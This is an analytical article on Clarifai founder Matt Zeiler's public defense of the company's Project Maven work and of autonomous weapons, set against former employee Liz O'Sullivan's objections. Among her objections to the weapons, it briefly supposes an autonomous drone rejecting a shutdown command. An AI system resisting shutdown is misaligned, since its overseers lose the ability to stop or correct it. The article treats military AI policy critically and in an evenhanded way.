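# Matt Zeiler's public defense of Clarifai's military work and of autonomous weapons

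## Clarifai, Project Maven and the dispute that made the work public

Matt Zeiler is a computer scientist who founded the image-recognition company Clarifai in New York in 2013 and was its chief executive while it worked for the US military. In 2017 Clarifai joined Project Maven, a Defense Department program that applies AI to military intelligence, at first to drone video. Zeiler began publicly defending that work in June 2018. By early 2019, after an employee's open letter, he was also saying that he expected the technology to be used in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

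Clarifai sells computer vision software, which finds and labels objects in images and video. Zeiler had worked on one of the main techniques, the convolutional neural network, for his doctorate, and had placed at the top of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest. The company's early business was mostly civilian. Customers used the software to screen web forums for inappropriate pictures and to sort goods in online stores, according to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*, and doctors used it to spot diseases, according to NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons, Some Workers Take a Stand*. The company had raised $40 million, but most of its contracts were small and a few customers supplied most of its revenue. A person who knew its finances told Bloomberg that sales were slow in 2017. One former employee called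 Maven a lifeline. Zeiler disputed that, saying Clarifai had no cash flow problems and had recently had some profitable months.

### What Project Maven asked of computer vision

The Pentagon told NPR that it created Maven, also known as Algorithmic Warfare, in April 2017, and that the first task was to use computer vision for drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). A drone can film for hours, and someone has to review the footage and note what is in it. The software's narrow job was to find and label people and vehicles in the video so that analysts could count and follow them without watching every minute.

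To train this kind of software, people label the objects in a large set of images by hand, and the training process adjusts the network until its labels match theirs. The network can then label new footage. By December 2017, Project Maven had 150,000 hand-labeled images for its first training sets. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told NPR that computer vision could be more accurate than people, who might miss or misunderstand something, but he had serious ethical concerns about Maven.

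Activists in the technology industry worried about where Maven would lead because labeling video for an analyst, though some way from firing a weapon, is also the first step for a weapon that finds its own targets. Computer vision is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Zeiler emphasized this in a Clarifai blog post, *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), writing that the company used the same version of its software for Maven that any developer or business could get, and that the capabilities developed there could also help with disaster response and search and rescue. The same flexibility would make it just as easy to adapt the software from video analysis to weapons.

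### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

People who write about these weapons usually classify them by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises and can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, has a human in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop. A weapon that needs no further intervention once activated has the human out of the loop.

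The match is inexact in borderline cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade sending a drone swarm against a particular tank formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, or whether the operator's original choice of target no longer applies.

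While Clarifai worked on Maven, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in May 2017. It required designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon kept that wording when it reissued the directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change" in a Pentagon news item posted by DoD ManTech, the Defense Department's manufacturing technology program.

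Human judgment in this sense does not require a person to approve every attack. Michael Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and that its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the Navy has used since 1980 to defend ships. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles come in at once. Horowitz counts both the commander's authorization and the operator's decision to switch modes as human judgment.

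Another of Horowitz's examples, closer to Clarifai's business, is a hypothetical air-to-air missile for places where communications have failed. It uses a computer vision algorithm to look for its target after launch, and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz considers it enough that a commander has authorized the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, although no one approves the particular aircraft it selects. The US government has deliberately kept the standard loose. In an August 2018 white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

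The firmer requirements are procedural. Weapons must go through realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review, along with supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks and target only materiel. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. The 2023 directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which would include software that only labels video for analysts.

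Pentagon officials do not always describe the rule accurately. In June 2026, one official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, but the directive's text contains no such requirement.

The directive may also change soon. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego then wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies on such a short timetable. The 90 days ran out in early September. It is unclear whether the department has issued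 the update, and the 2023 version remains the latest confirmed one.

### How the work became public

Some Clarifai employees thought the Maven contract went against a decision the company had already made. A few years earlier, the staff had discussed two controversial types of customer, the pornography industry and the military, and three people with knowledge of the conversation told Bloomberg that Clarifai decided to avoid both. Zeiler acknowledged the discussions but said he never ruled out working with the military. Clarifai continued to turn away pornography companies.

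The Defense Department hired Clarifai for Maven in the summer of 2017. Amy Liu, who worked on the project, said the contract was worth $7 million for six months; Clarifai would not comment on the figure. Three people familiar with the project said the contract was much larger than any of the company's commercial deals. Zeiler told Bloomberg that he always saw it as a tryout with the department. About ten people worked on the project. Zeiler offered them financial incentives and warned them that they might have to work through holidays. At first they sat in a windowless room with its glass doors covered, and colleagues walking past wondered what was going on inside.

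Liu made the work public in June 2018, when she filed a complaint with the Defense Department alleging that Clarifai had suffered a security breach, and spoke to Wired. Wired published Tom Simonite's article, "Startup Working on Contentious Pentagon AI Project Was Hacked", on June 12. Liu had left the company by then. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server* describes her as a former marketing executive and says she alleged that Clarifai let her go after she insisted that it report the compromised server. As Wired reported it, she objected to secrecy and poor security, not to military AI as such.

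The story came out at a bad time for Maven. Google, its best-known contractor, had told employees on June 1 that it would not renew its contract, after several thousand employees demanded that it stop and some of them resigned. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* pointed out that Google's departure could leave the Pentagon relying on smaller companies with weaker security. Zeiler had at first declined to confirm to Wired that Clarifai was involved in Maven. In the post he published on Wednesday, June 13, he confirmed the work, wrote that its goal was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians, and used most of the remaining space to address Wired's allegations.

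### Two accounts of the breach

Both sides agree that an intruder reached a Clarifai server in the fall of 2017. Zeiler described it as an "untargeted bot" on an isolated research server, separate from customer systems. He added that government customers did not run on Clarifai's infrastructure. He also said that an independent security firm, which he did not name, had helped the company establish that the bot took no data, algorithms or code.

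Wired described a much more serious breach. Simonite had seen an initial incident report, according to which the attack could have compromised all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data. A former employee's lawsuit traced the breach to a source in Russia, but a Clarifai spokesperson disputed that Russian actors had targeted the company. The two accounts of the data conflict less than they seem to, because an early report on an intrusion normally covers what an attacker might have reached, while a later audit tries to establish what the attacker did reach. Zeiler's account is stronger if the audit was thorough, but readers had only his summary of it.

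They also differed over when the Pentagon found out. According to Axios's summary of the Wired article, two people told Wired that Clarifai did not inform the Defense Department for at least several weeks. Zeiler answered that the company had been forthcoming, and that it had notified customers voluntarily and had also notified the relevant team at the department. He gave no dates, but wrote that customers were told only after a full assessment with an outside audit. That takes time, so his account is consistent with the delay Wired reported. He also rejected the article's allegations about Clarifai's general counsel, Caroline McCaffery, and credited her with starting the decision to tell customers. When Bloomberg later asked Liu for an interview, she declined and said she had reached a settlement that forbade it.

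### What the staff knew

The dispute over whether Clarifai had been candid with its employees lasted longer and did more damage inside the company. Zeiler wrote in the post that everyone on the project knew what the work was, and that the wider company heard about it as "a government initiative" once the first contract was final. He repeated the first claim to NPR in 2019, saying he had briefed everybody he asked to take part before anyone wrote any code.

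Three former employees remembered it differently, telling Bloomberg that Zeiler at first did not fully explain the project even to people working directly on it, and that he had not done this with any other contract. A person who had worked on the project told NPR that many in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for. The team later got an email with some details, including a brief reference to Project Maven.

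The two sides barely conflict over what the wider staff knew. "A government initiative" could mean almost anything, and Zeiler did not claim to have told the whole company at the outset that the customer was the military. They do contradict each other about the ten or so people on the project. The witnesses against Zeiler are anonymous, and some of them may have spoken to more than one outlet, but they describe the same thing, and he had an obvious interest in denying it. Perhaps there were briefings but they were vague, which would fit most of what both sides have said, though not Zeiler's claim that everyone understood the work.

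Even Maven's critics inside Clarifai told Bloomberg that they could not tell how many people opposed the project itself. Zeiler said that two people asked to leave the project, one because of a personal objection to working with the government, and the company reassigned both. At least two others left Clarifai because they feared that military work would crowd out everything else. Some resented that Zeiler had not reopened the earlier discussion before signing. Four former employees said that his lack of candor had hurt morale, recruitment and trust within the company.

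Zeiler announced in the post that Clarifai expected to win more government customers and was opening an office in Washington. Later in 2018 that office became Neural Net One, a subsidiary for government work only, with 11 people, more than a tenth of Clarifai's workforce. Zeiler gave staffing issues as one reason for keeping it separate, and said the company had spent several months developing an ethics department. Sean Alger, whom he had hired to build the subsidiary, said employees had responded well to Maven in an internal poll, but gave no numbers. Alger also saw an advantage in the protests at other companies. He told Bloomberg that Google was one of his largest competitors, and that his own chances would improve if it wanted to leave the market.

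## Zeiler's case for military work and autonomous weapons

Zeiler first defended the Maven contract in a post on Clarifai's blog on June 13, 2018. He began with the company's mission, "to accelerate the progress of humanity with continually improving AI", and wrote that, after careful consideration, the company had found its goal for Maven, saving the lives of soldiers and civilians, "unequivocally aligned" with that mission. He also wrote that responsibility was one of Clarifai's core values, and he took it to mean using the company's resources for society's best interests, including America's security.

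He did not explain how labeling drone video would save anyone. Most likely, it would help analysts miss less of the footage, so they could warn troops of a threat sooner and notice civilians near a target. His other two reasons addressed worries about the military as a customer. He mentioned disaster response and search and rescue, which even an opponent of drone warfare could support. And because the Pentagon was using the same version of the software as everybody else, he could present Maven as an ordinary software sale.

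In the post, Zeiler encouraged employees to join the debate about the "potential uses and abuses" of AI, and promised that Clarifai would keep evaluating its role in every project, government or commercial. He did not mention weapons or accuracy, or say what the company would do if its software began to help select targets.

### The business case and Neural Net One

By December 2018, Zeiler was also making a business case. He told Bloomberg that government contracting "has the potential to grow faster than the commercial side", which fits his description of Maven as a tryout. The Pentagon allocated only $16 million to Maven in fiscal 2018 and $13.9 million in fiscal 2019, but the work that might follow was a larger opportunity. Chris Cornillie, an analyst at Bloomberg Government, counted more than two dozen open federal solicitations that required computer vision or image processing, mostly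 for work at the Defense Department.

When asked about the staff's earlier discussion of military customers, Zeiler replied by email that Clarifai would "continue to revisit opportunities, markets and technologies" as it evolved, meaning that he did not consider the old decision binding. Matt Murphy, an investor who sat on Clarifai's board, called the new direction a good thing "from a patriotic standpoint".

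Zeiler expected disputes like the one over Maven to become less common as people accepted that the technology was useful. He asked Bloomberg's reporter to imagine that someone had taken a child from a grocery store, and whether a parent would want the search to use the best technology or tools from the 1970s and 1980s and a lot of manual work. "It's a tradeoff," he said. The example illustrates the harm that refusing the technology could do. It also shifts the discussion from drones over a war zone to a police search at home, where hardly anyone would object to the goal.

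The interview coincided with the December 6 launch of the government subsidiary, Neural Net One. Clarifai's (2018) press release listed applications such as finding missing people and disaster victims, tracking objects in aerial and satellite images, and tightening security at borders and airports. Alger, the subsidiary's head, predicted that its applications would save "countless lives". Zeiler said that the subsidiary's work would "help the U.S. lead the world" in developing AI to protect "our global community", which hinted at the argument about international competition he made more bluntly a few months later.

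Bloomberg reported that the subsidiary would pursue defense and intelligence contracts. Alger talked at length about its other work, which involved disaster survivors, missing children and climate change, but was vague about the military. He said Clarifai had "solutions around aerial and satellite imagery" that detected objects and their type. Neither he nor Zeiler would predict how much of the company's business might eventually come from government.

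### The staff meeting of January 2019

In January 2019, Liz O'Sullivan, an employee whom Clarifai had chosen as a future ethics adviser, raised the question that Zeiler had left open in the post. She sent an open letter to him and the whole staff asking where their work was headed. She also asked him to sign the autonomous weapons pledge, whose signatories promise not to take part in or support lethal autonomous weapons. She told NPR that she sent the letter on the night of January 16, that Zeiler spoke at a staff meeting a week later, and that she quit the next day.

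Cade Metz's New York Times article *Is Ethical A.I. Even Possible?* (2019) gives slightly later dates, with the letter in late January and the meeting a few days after it. Three people, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, told Metz that Zeiler said at the meeting that Clarifai's technology would one day contribute to autonomous weapons.

O'Sullivan has described the same meeting in two ways. She told NPR that Zeiler said the technology "was likely to be used for weapons", and for autonomous weapons in particular, which closely matches what Metz's sources remembered. Her essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work on Building Killer Robots* (2019), went further, saying Zeiler announced that he was "totally willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to our government". She cited the Times for this, but Metz had reported only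 that the technology would contribute to such weapons, not that Zeiler offered to sell it for them.

Zeiler told NPR that Clarifai would not build missiles "or any kind of stuff like that", but that its technology would be useful for them. He also predicted where Clarifai's work with the Defense Department and its contractors would lead: "I do think it will make its way into autonomous weapons." Metz noted that the Pentagon said it had not used AI from Clarifai or Google for offensive purposes.

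Someone who predicts that a technology will end up in weapons may deplore that outcome, accept it and carry on with the work, or advocate it in the belief that the weapons would do good. NPR quoted Zeiler making the prediction, and there is good evidence that he accepted the outcome. Clarifai was actively seeking the partnerships he mentioned, and he turned down the pledge. Angwin (2021), a journalist who interviewed O'Sullivan for The Markup, describes the resignation as a protest against that refusal.

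O'Sullivan's word "willing" is therefore a fair summary of Zeiler's position, although neither Metz nor NPR quotes him offering to sell software for a particular autonomous weapon. His remark about missiles does not contradict her, because he ruled out making the weapon but did not rule out supplying a part of it. A company can sell the software that recognizes a target while another contractor builds the missile.

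### The precision argument

Zeiler defended the weapons themselves in a statement to the Times. He said AI was "an essential tool in helping weapons become more accurate" and would reduce collateral damage, civilian casualties and friendly fire. In the 2018 post, the promise to save lives had rested on Clarifai's contribution to a program for analyzing drone video, not on more accurate weapons.

The quoted statement is about weapons in general and would apply equally to a guided bomb that needs a person's approval before every strike. Metz paraphrased Zeiler as making a bolder claim, that autonomous weapons would ultimately save lives because they would be more accurate than weapons under human control. Zeiler is not known to have disputed this. If Metz paraphrased him correctly, Zeiler was advocating these weapons, not just predicting and accepting them.

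A few weeks earlier, while discussing police use of face recognition, he had explained why a machine might do better than a person. In Synced's *David vs Goliath* (2019), an interview published on February 5, he predicted that AI would surpass people in accuracy, speed and the amount of data it could handle, and would make better and less biased judgments. He said that everyone has biases, and that people get tired, hungry and stressed, while machines do not. He conceded that a truly biased system could make a poor judgment. But as companies collected more training data and worked to remove bias, he expected the software to make better calls "than any one randomly selected law enforcement person".

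He was not discussing soldiers, but the same reasoning applies to them and supplies a premise that the statement to the Times lacked. A drone operator at the end of a long shift may mistake a farmer for a fighter. Software trained on enough examples does not get tired, and engineers can retrain it after a mistake and send the improved version to every weapon that uses it. If it identifies targets more reliably than the operator does, leaving the decision to the operator leads to avoidable deaths. On this view, an autonomous weapon should be judged against how people actually perform in combat, and it need not be perfect to be an improvement.

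Zeiler's second reason for expecting less harm, he told NPR, was that many targets are not people. He said that soldiers have a mission and that Clarifai could give them the best technology to carry it out accurately. "In the worst case", he said, there might be a human life at the other end, but in many cases the target might be a weapons cache with nobody around, or a bridge whose destruction would slow an enemy's advance. He also said the technology would help save American soldiers and reduce civilian casualties by making weapons more accurate.

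These examples support the precision argument where it is easiest to accept. A bridge is large and does not move, and the software does not have to tell civilians from combatants to target it. Zeiler admitted that the harder case would arise and that Clarifai's technology might help kill people, but he thought an accurate weapon was better than an inaccurate one in that case.

### The argument from China

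Zeiler also told NPR that countries like China were already putting AI into weapons and that the United States needed to step up its efforts. NPR paraphrased this part of the interview, so his exact words are unknown. Milder forms of the idea had appeared since 2018, first in the post's reference to America's security and then in his hope that Neural Net One would help the country lead the world.

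The argument about competition with China does not depend on the argument about precision. Even someone who wished that nobody would build autonomous weapons might want the United States to have them if China did. If Clarifai stayed out, China's program would continue and the Pentagon would have one less supplier. Zeiler could therefore answer an employee who doubted that AI would make weapons more accurate, because in his view the United States must not fall behind even if it didn't.

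He returned to the point years later, when the hosts of Stack Overflow's podcast episode *A student of Geoff Hinton, Yann LeCun, and Jeff Dean* (2024) asked him about regulating AI. He favored more rules on who owns the images and video that companies use for training. But he thought slowing innovation would be "very detrimental", because countries that took regulation less seriously would overtake the United States. He said this was very much on the minds of Clarifai's military customers, and that falling behind on national security was "scary for everybody".

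### From an ethics officer to trust in the company

Metz reported that after the 2018 post, Zeiler announced a new management position to ensure that all of Clarifai's work was ethically sound. The company never filled it. At the staff meeting in January 2019, Zeiler said that internal ethics officers did not suit a small company like Clarifai.

Clarifai's small size, roughly 100 employees, does not alone explain the reversal, because the company was just as small in December 2018, when by Zeiler's account it was developing an ethics department. The timing made the reversal look worse, because Zeiler abandoned the idea at the same meeting where he answered the letter from O'Sullivan, who was to have been an ethics adviser.

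He offered the company's own judgment instead. In an interview for The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face* (July 2019), he said that people needed to have "some level of trust" that companies like Clarifai would use powerful technology well. He was willing to sell face recognition to police departments, militaries and foreign governments in the right circumstances, which he did not specify, and saw no sense in restricting sales to entire countries.

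Clarifai did sometimes respond to pressure from employees. Zeiler told the Times that in 2018 the company had shut down a project to collect images from Insecam, a website that taps into surveillance cameras without authorization, after some employees protested. The company had not yet gathered any images. The shutdown is some evidence that Clarifai deserved the trust he was asking for, although it was employees who objected to the project.

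Zeiler's opposition to blanket restrictions is in tension with his argument about China, in which AI is an advantage that one country holds over another. The two positions are compatible if Clarifai would have refused any sale that strengthened a rival's military. Clarifai had no published rule or ethics officer, so outsiders could not check whether it would have.

### After 2019

Zeiler does not appear to have spoken publicly about autonomous weapons since 2019, though he has often talked about government work. The notes to ARK Invest's *Exploring the Infinite Prospects of Computer Vision AI with Matt Zeiler*, a podcast episode from about seven years after he founded Clarifai, mention his pride in working with the government, the Defense Department's use of the software in disaster recovery, and competition between the United States and China. In *Advance AI for good*, an essay about his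 hopes for 2022, Zeiler called AI "a tool whose goodness depends on how we use it". He repeated that computers never tire, but applied the point to food production, healthcare and climate change. The notes to Eye On A.I.'s *Why Government And Enterprises Choose Clarifai For AI Ops* (2025) cover running AI models cheaply and securely, and list no discussion of weapons.

He came closest to the subject on The Stack Overflow Podcast in 2024. He said that decisions in defense and intelligence "could mean life or death", so the AI had to be as accurate and reliable as possible. He therefore saw many military uses for older kinds of AI, which are more predictable than generative models. In 2019 he had presented accuracy as something AI would bring to weapons, whereas here he described it as a standard the AI had to meet first. The two ideas are consistent, and he was not discussing autonomous weapons,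 so the change of emphasis is weak evidence that his views changed.

Clarifai moved closer to the military in 2021. Early that year it created a Public Sector Advisory Council, whose members included Robert Ashley, a retired general who had led the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Barbara Fast, a retired Army general with a career in intelligence. In May, Clarifai (2021) announced that Jacqueline Tame, former acting deputy director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was joining them. In June, Clarifai's *Ellen M. Lord, former Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment* (2021) announced the most senior recruit. Lord had been in charge of the Pentagon's acquisition policy, and before that had run Textron Systems, a defense manufacturer. Zeiler said he was "humbled by the opportunity" to work with her in serving the government's missions.

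The company's marketing became more openly military than the 2018 post. *AI for Military, Civilian, Intelligence, and State Agencies*, an undated Clarifai web page, offered to turn "mountains of data into plans of action" in support of "the warfighter". It advertised a top secret facility clearance and listed two customers, the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the military's most sensitive missions, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. In a sponsored article for Intelligence Community News, also undated, Clarifai described a technological arms race with China and Russia and said many active military deployments were using its technology. It listed recognizing and tracking threats among the technology's uses. Neither text mentions autonomous weapons, so they confirm Zeiler's commitment to defense work but not his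 prediction about where the software would end up.

In May 2026, Zeiler left Clarifai to become senior vice president of research at Nebius, an AI cloud company in Amsterdam. Nebius (2026) announced that it was taking on Clarifai's core engineering and research team, buying its patents on running AI models efficiently, and licensing the related software. The license excludes Clarifai's older computer vision models and everything associated with its US government and defense programs. Zeiler repeated the exclusion in Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026), where he said he was moving for Nebius's computing power and the chance to keep his team together and lead new research.

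Neither Zeiler nor Nebius explained why the defense programs were left out or said who would run them. Nebius wanted technology for its cloud business, and as a Dutch company it would have had difficulty taking over the defense programs under US rules on foreign control of companies with security clearances. The exclusion therefore doesn't show that Zeiler had changed his mind about military work.

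## The case made by Liz O'Sullivan and the campaign against autonomous weapons

Liz O'Sullivan ran data operations at Clarifai, so she saw the software's mistakes firsthand. Her team gathered training images, sent them out for labeling and tried to keep bias out of the models. She told Angwin that the models failed in ways nobody could have predicted. When one mistook a baby for a bicycle, the developers could not explain why.

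O'Sullivan had assumed autonomous weapons were a problem for the distant future. Then Clarifai's staff learned the name Project Maven and found its website, which showed that the work involved drone photography of the Middle East. She realized that existing technology was good enough to build a crude autonomous weapon. In *I was ready to risk it all*, an undated Nobel Women's Initiative interview, she said she first tried to change the company from inside. She wanted it to limit who could buy its face recognition and which Pentagon projects it accepted, and to take autonomous weapons off its roadmap.

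### The open letter and the pledge

O'Sullivan spent weeks writing her three-page letter of January 16, 2019. She wrote it on behalf of a group of employees, according to the Associated Press article *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019). She said the group was beginning to worry about "what we are all working so hard to build". NPR reported that she asked whether Zeiler would tell employees who the customers were, whether the company would vet how customers used the software, and whether it cared if they used it to hurt people.

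UNC Alumni's *Sounding an alarm about AI* quotes O'Sullivan asking whether Clarifai, or any private company, could know if the military would combine its aerial object recognition with drones that kill "without a human in the loop". Zeiler's assurance that Clarifai would not build missiles does not address this, because a supplier's good intentions do not protect anyone if it cannot find out how its software is used.

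She therefore asked for commitments in advance, including a signature on the autonomous weapons pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, had launched the pledge in July 2018, and the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) reproduced its text that month. The pledge rules out the development, manufacture, trade and use of lethal autonomous weapons. Clarifai could arguably have signed it and stayed in Maven, as long as Maven only labeled video for analysts, but it could not then have supplied the weapons Zeiler expected.

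O'Sullivan told the podcast Flash Forward that she really thought Zeiler would sign, and that it was not "too much to ask". But she told NPR she had realized before writing the letter that she could not change the company's direction. Perhaps she had given up on keeping Clarifai out of military work but still hoped for the narrower promise.

All these requests put the responsibility on the company. O'Sullivan saw no regulation that would keep object recognition out of autonomous weapons, so she asked Zeiler to set the limits himself.

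### The resignation

O'Sullivan quit the day after the staff meeting, crying and hugging colleagues as she left. She expected never to work in technology again, but she soon joined a startup that monitors companies' AI systems. She also joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots, and began advising the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that seeks a treaty against autonomous weapons.

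UNC Alumni asked O'Sullivan whether she would have left Clarifai over any weapons work. She said ordinary weapons would have made her uncomfortable too, but that Clarifai's specialty, locating objects in an image, was what a drone would need to select and destroy its own targets. With no rule against that use, she found it hard to imagine that nobody would try it.

Her own rule became much stricter than the pledge. In her March 6, 2019 essay for the ACLU, she wrote that a technology worker had no way to tell whether Maven was just about "counting things", as the Pentagon maintained, or was a targeting system for killer drones. She refused to work for any company that took part in Maven or gave the Pentagon dual-use research. Applied strictly, that rule would also exclude the disaster response software Zeiler often mentioned, if the Pentagon was the customer. But she told Flash Forward that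 it would be unfair to call everyone associated with such work evil.

She also changed her mind about who should set the limits. By August 2019 she was telling Maldonado that executives had more power than their workers and that legislation and regulation were the best way to bring about change.

### Six objections to autonomous weapons

In her ACLU essay, O'Sullivan fairly presents the military's case for autonomous drones. A remote pilot may lose the video feed just as a terrorist is about to act, and an enemy can jam the signal. A drone that needs no link would solve both problems. The other argument is that Russia and China are working on such drones anyway. O'Sullivan then gives six reasons for rejecting this case.

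O'Sullivan's first concern was accidents. Every recognition system has an error rate, and a weapon that misidentifies someone can kill the wrong person. She added that these systems often fail more on people with darker skin, who would then face a greater risk. Software also has bugs, and she imagined a solar-powered drone hunting for one face and rejecting the command to shut down.

In an NBC opinion article, *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*, O'Sullivan explained why she expected so many errors. A vision model recognizes only things that closely resemble its training images, and a change in the light, weather, camera angle or distance can make it fail. When her team at Clarifai corrected a mistake by adding photos, a new, unexpected one would appear. War makes this worse because the enemy is trying to cause mistakes. Researchers had already shown that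 slight noise added to an image could defeat a model even when the image looked normal to a person.

The second objection, hacking, makes the first harder to answer. Any channel through which a weapon receives commands, including a kill switch, gives a way in to an intruder, who could then turn a swarm on its owners. Designers could remove the channel, but then they could not recall a weapon that had gone wrong.

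Third, nobody may be able to explain why the weapon attacked. Even programmers often cannot reconstruct how their machine learning models reached a decision. O'Sullivan wrote that it is unacceptable "morally, legally, or practically" to have no answer when someone asks why a particular person died.

Fourth, a machine lacks moral context. Armed groups sometimes force local people to work for them. A soldier who meets an armed man can consider that possibility and be held accountable for the decision. The best software of 2019 could detect a person but could not tell whether someone had coerced that person.

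Her fifth objection was that machines would fight faster than people could follow. She wrote that early experiments with drone swarms had produced a different outcome every time, however the engineers arranged communication between the drones. Operators would press a button, wait, and try to work out afterward what had happened. Cheap manufacturing could make the swarms enormous, and in her worst-case scenario a swarm overwhelms a city within minutes.

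Her last objection was escalation. She argued that a government that risks none of its own soldiers can go to war more easily, and that distance makes killing easier for the people who order it. In support, she cited S.L.A. Marshall's book *Men Against Fire* for the claim that over 70 percent of bullets in the Second World War were not aimed to kill. Marshall actually claimed that most infantrymen in combat did not fire at all, and historians doubt that he had the data to support this. Her argument about governments going to war more easily does not depend on Marshall's claim.

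Better engineering might reduce accidents and improve security against hackers, but it would not address escalation and could make the problem of speed worse. O'Sullivan told Flash Forward that the technology was "even scarier" if it worked well than if it worked poorly. An opponent can therefore accept everything Zeiler said about accuracy and still object to the weapons.

Her prediction that the weapons would be easy to fool is in some tension with her prediction that nobody could defend against them. In the NBC article she suggested that soldiers might hide tanks under colorful reflective netting, but in the ACLU essay she described a city with no defense. Both could be true if armies can prepare countermeasures and civilians cannot.

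### Two mistakes in the essay

O'Sullivan wrote that in 2014 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk led thousands of researchers in pledging never to contribute to autonomous weapons. She seems to have merged two documents. Hawking and Musk signed an open letter in 2015 that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons but did not commit its signers to stay out of the work. The pledge dates from July 2018, four months after Hawking died. It was only six months old when Zeiler turned it down, so he was not breaking with a promise his field had made years earlier.

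She also wrote that Pentagon policy required a "human in the loop" for every kill decision, with a loophole that could allow an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 has never required that, only the looser standard of appropriate human judgment. Her mistake made the policy sound stricter than it was, so correcting it strengthens her case for a new rule. By 2021 she was describing the policy correctly, telling Angwin that the supposed prohibitions were "merely cosmetic" and that the United States had kept the right to use as much autonomy as it saw fit.

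### Her answer to the precision argument

In September 2021, Angwin put the precision argument to O'Sullivan, who called it "a faith-based argument". O'Sullivan said she had never seen evidence that computers were better than people at identifying human qualities, and that nobody could "infer from the exterior" what a person intends. Drone images are also small and low in resolution, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

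O'Sullivan's point about intent challenges the idea that target selection is mainly a matter of recognition. Software may learn to spot a rifle very reliably, but the image may not show whether the man carrying it is a fighter, a shepherd guarding his animals or someone acting under threat. More training images of rifles will not help with that. People would not necessarily do better, since an operator watching the same blurry video cannot see intent either, but a person may know something about the village or decide to wait.

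She then supposed that AI did improve accuracy by a small percentage. Armies would not send one autonomous drone at a time, she said, but "a swarm of a thousand". If 100 attacks with a 10 percent error rate become 1,000 attacks with a 5 percent error rate, the number of wrongful attacks rises from 10 to 50 even though the error rate has halved. In his public statements, Zeiler compared one weapon with another and did not consider how many more attacks a cheaper weapon might make possible.

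O'Sullivan answered the argument about China by saying that an arms race would repeat the logic of the Cold War. In the NBC article, she proposed that the United States put its research into countermeasures and support an international ban. If camouflage and deception made the weapons less useful, Russia and China would have less reason to build them or to stay outside the ban. She did not say what would happen if they retrained their software to recognize each new disguise, which her own experience suggests they could do at least sometimes.

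### PAX's survey and the campaign's statement

In August 2019, seven months after O'Sullivan resigned, the Dutch peace organization PAX, which had helped found the campaign, published *Don't be evil?*, a survey of 50 technology companies. PAX rated each company on whether it developed technology relevant to autonomous weapons, worked on relevant military projects, and had committed not to contribute to the weapons. According to PAX's press release, *Google and IBM aren't building lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the companies came from 12 countries, and PAX asked each of them about its activities and policies.

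Klare (2019) reports in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* that PAX rated seven companies as following best practice, 22 as a medium concern and 21 as a high concern. Google was in the best group, and Amazon, Microsoft and Intel were in the worst.

PAX placed Clarifai in the high concern group too. Klare describes that group as companies that worked on military uses of relevant technology and refused to answer the survey, so Clarifai apparently did not answer. Companies could receive the medium rating if they told PAX that their military work did not include autonomous weapons. A reply might therefore have helped Clarifai, but Zeiler would have had trouble making that claim convincingly after his statements earlier in the year.

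The rating is good evidence that Clarifai had no public policy against contributing to autonomous weapons, but not that the company had helped build one. PAX thanks O'Sullivan in the report, so its assessment of Clarifai may not be fully independent of hers.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used the survey in *Inaction by states allows tech companies and a handful of governments*, a press release dated October 21, 2019. The release listed Clarifai with Microsoft, Amazon, Anduril and Palantir among the companies at highest risk of endangering the world by developing killer robots. The weekend before, campaigners had taken a robot to the offices of four of the five, including Clarifai's, with the message "Not all robots will be friendly."

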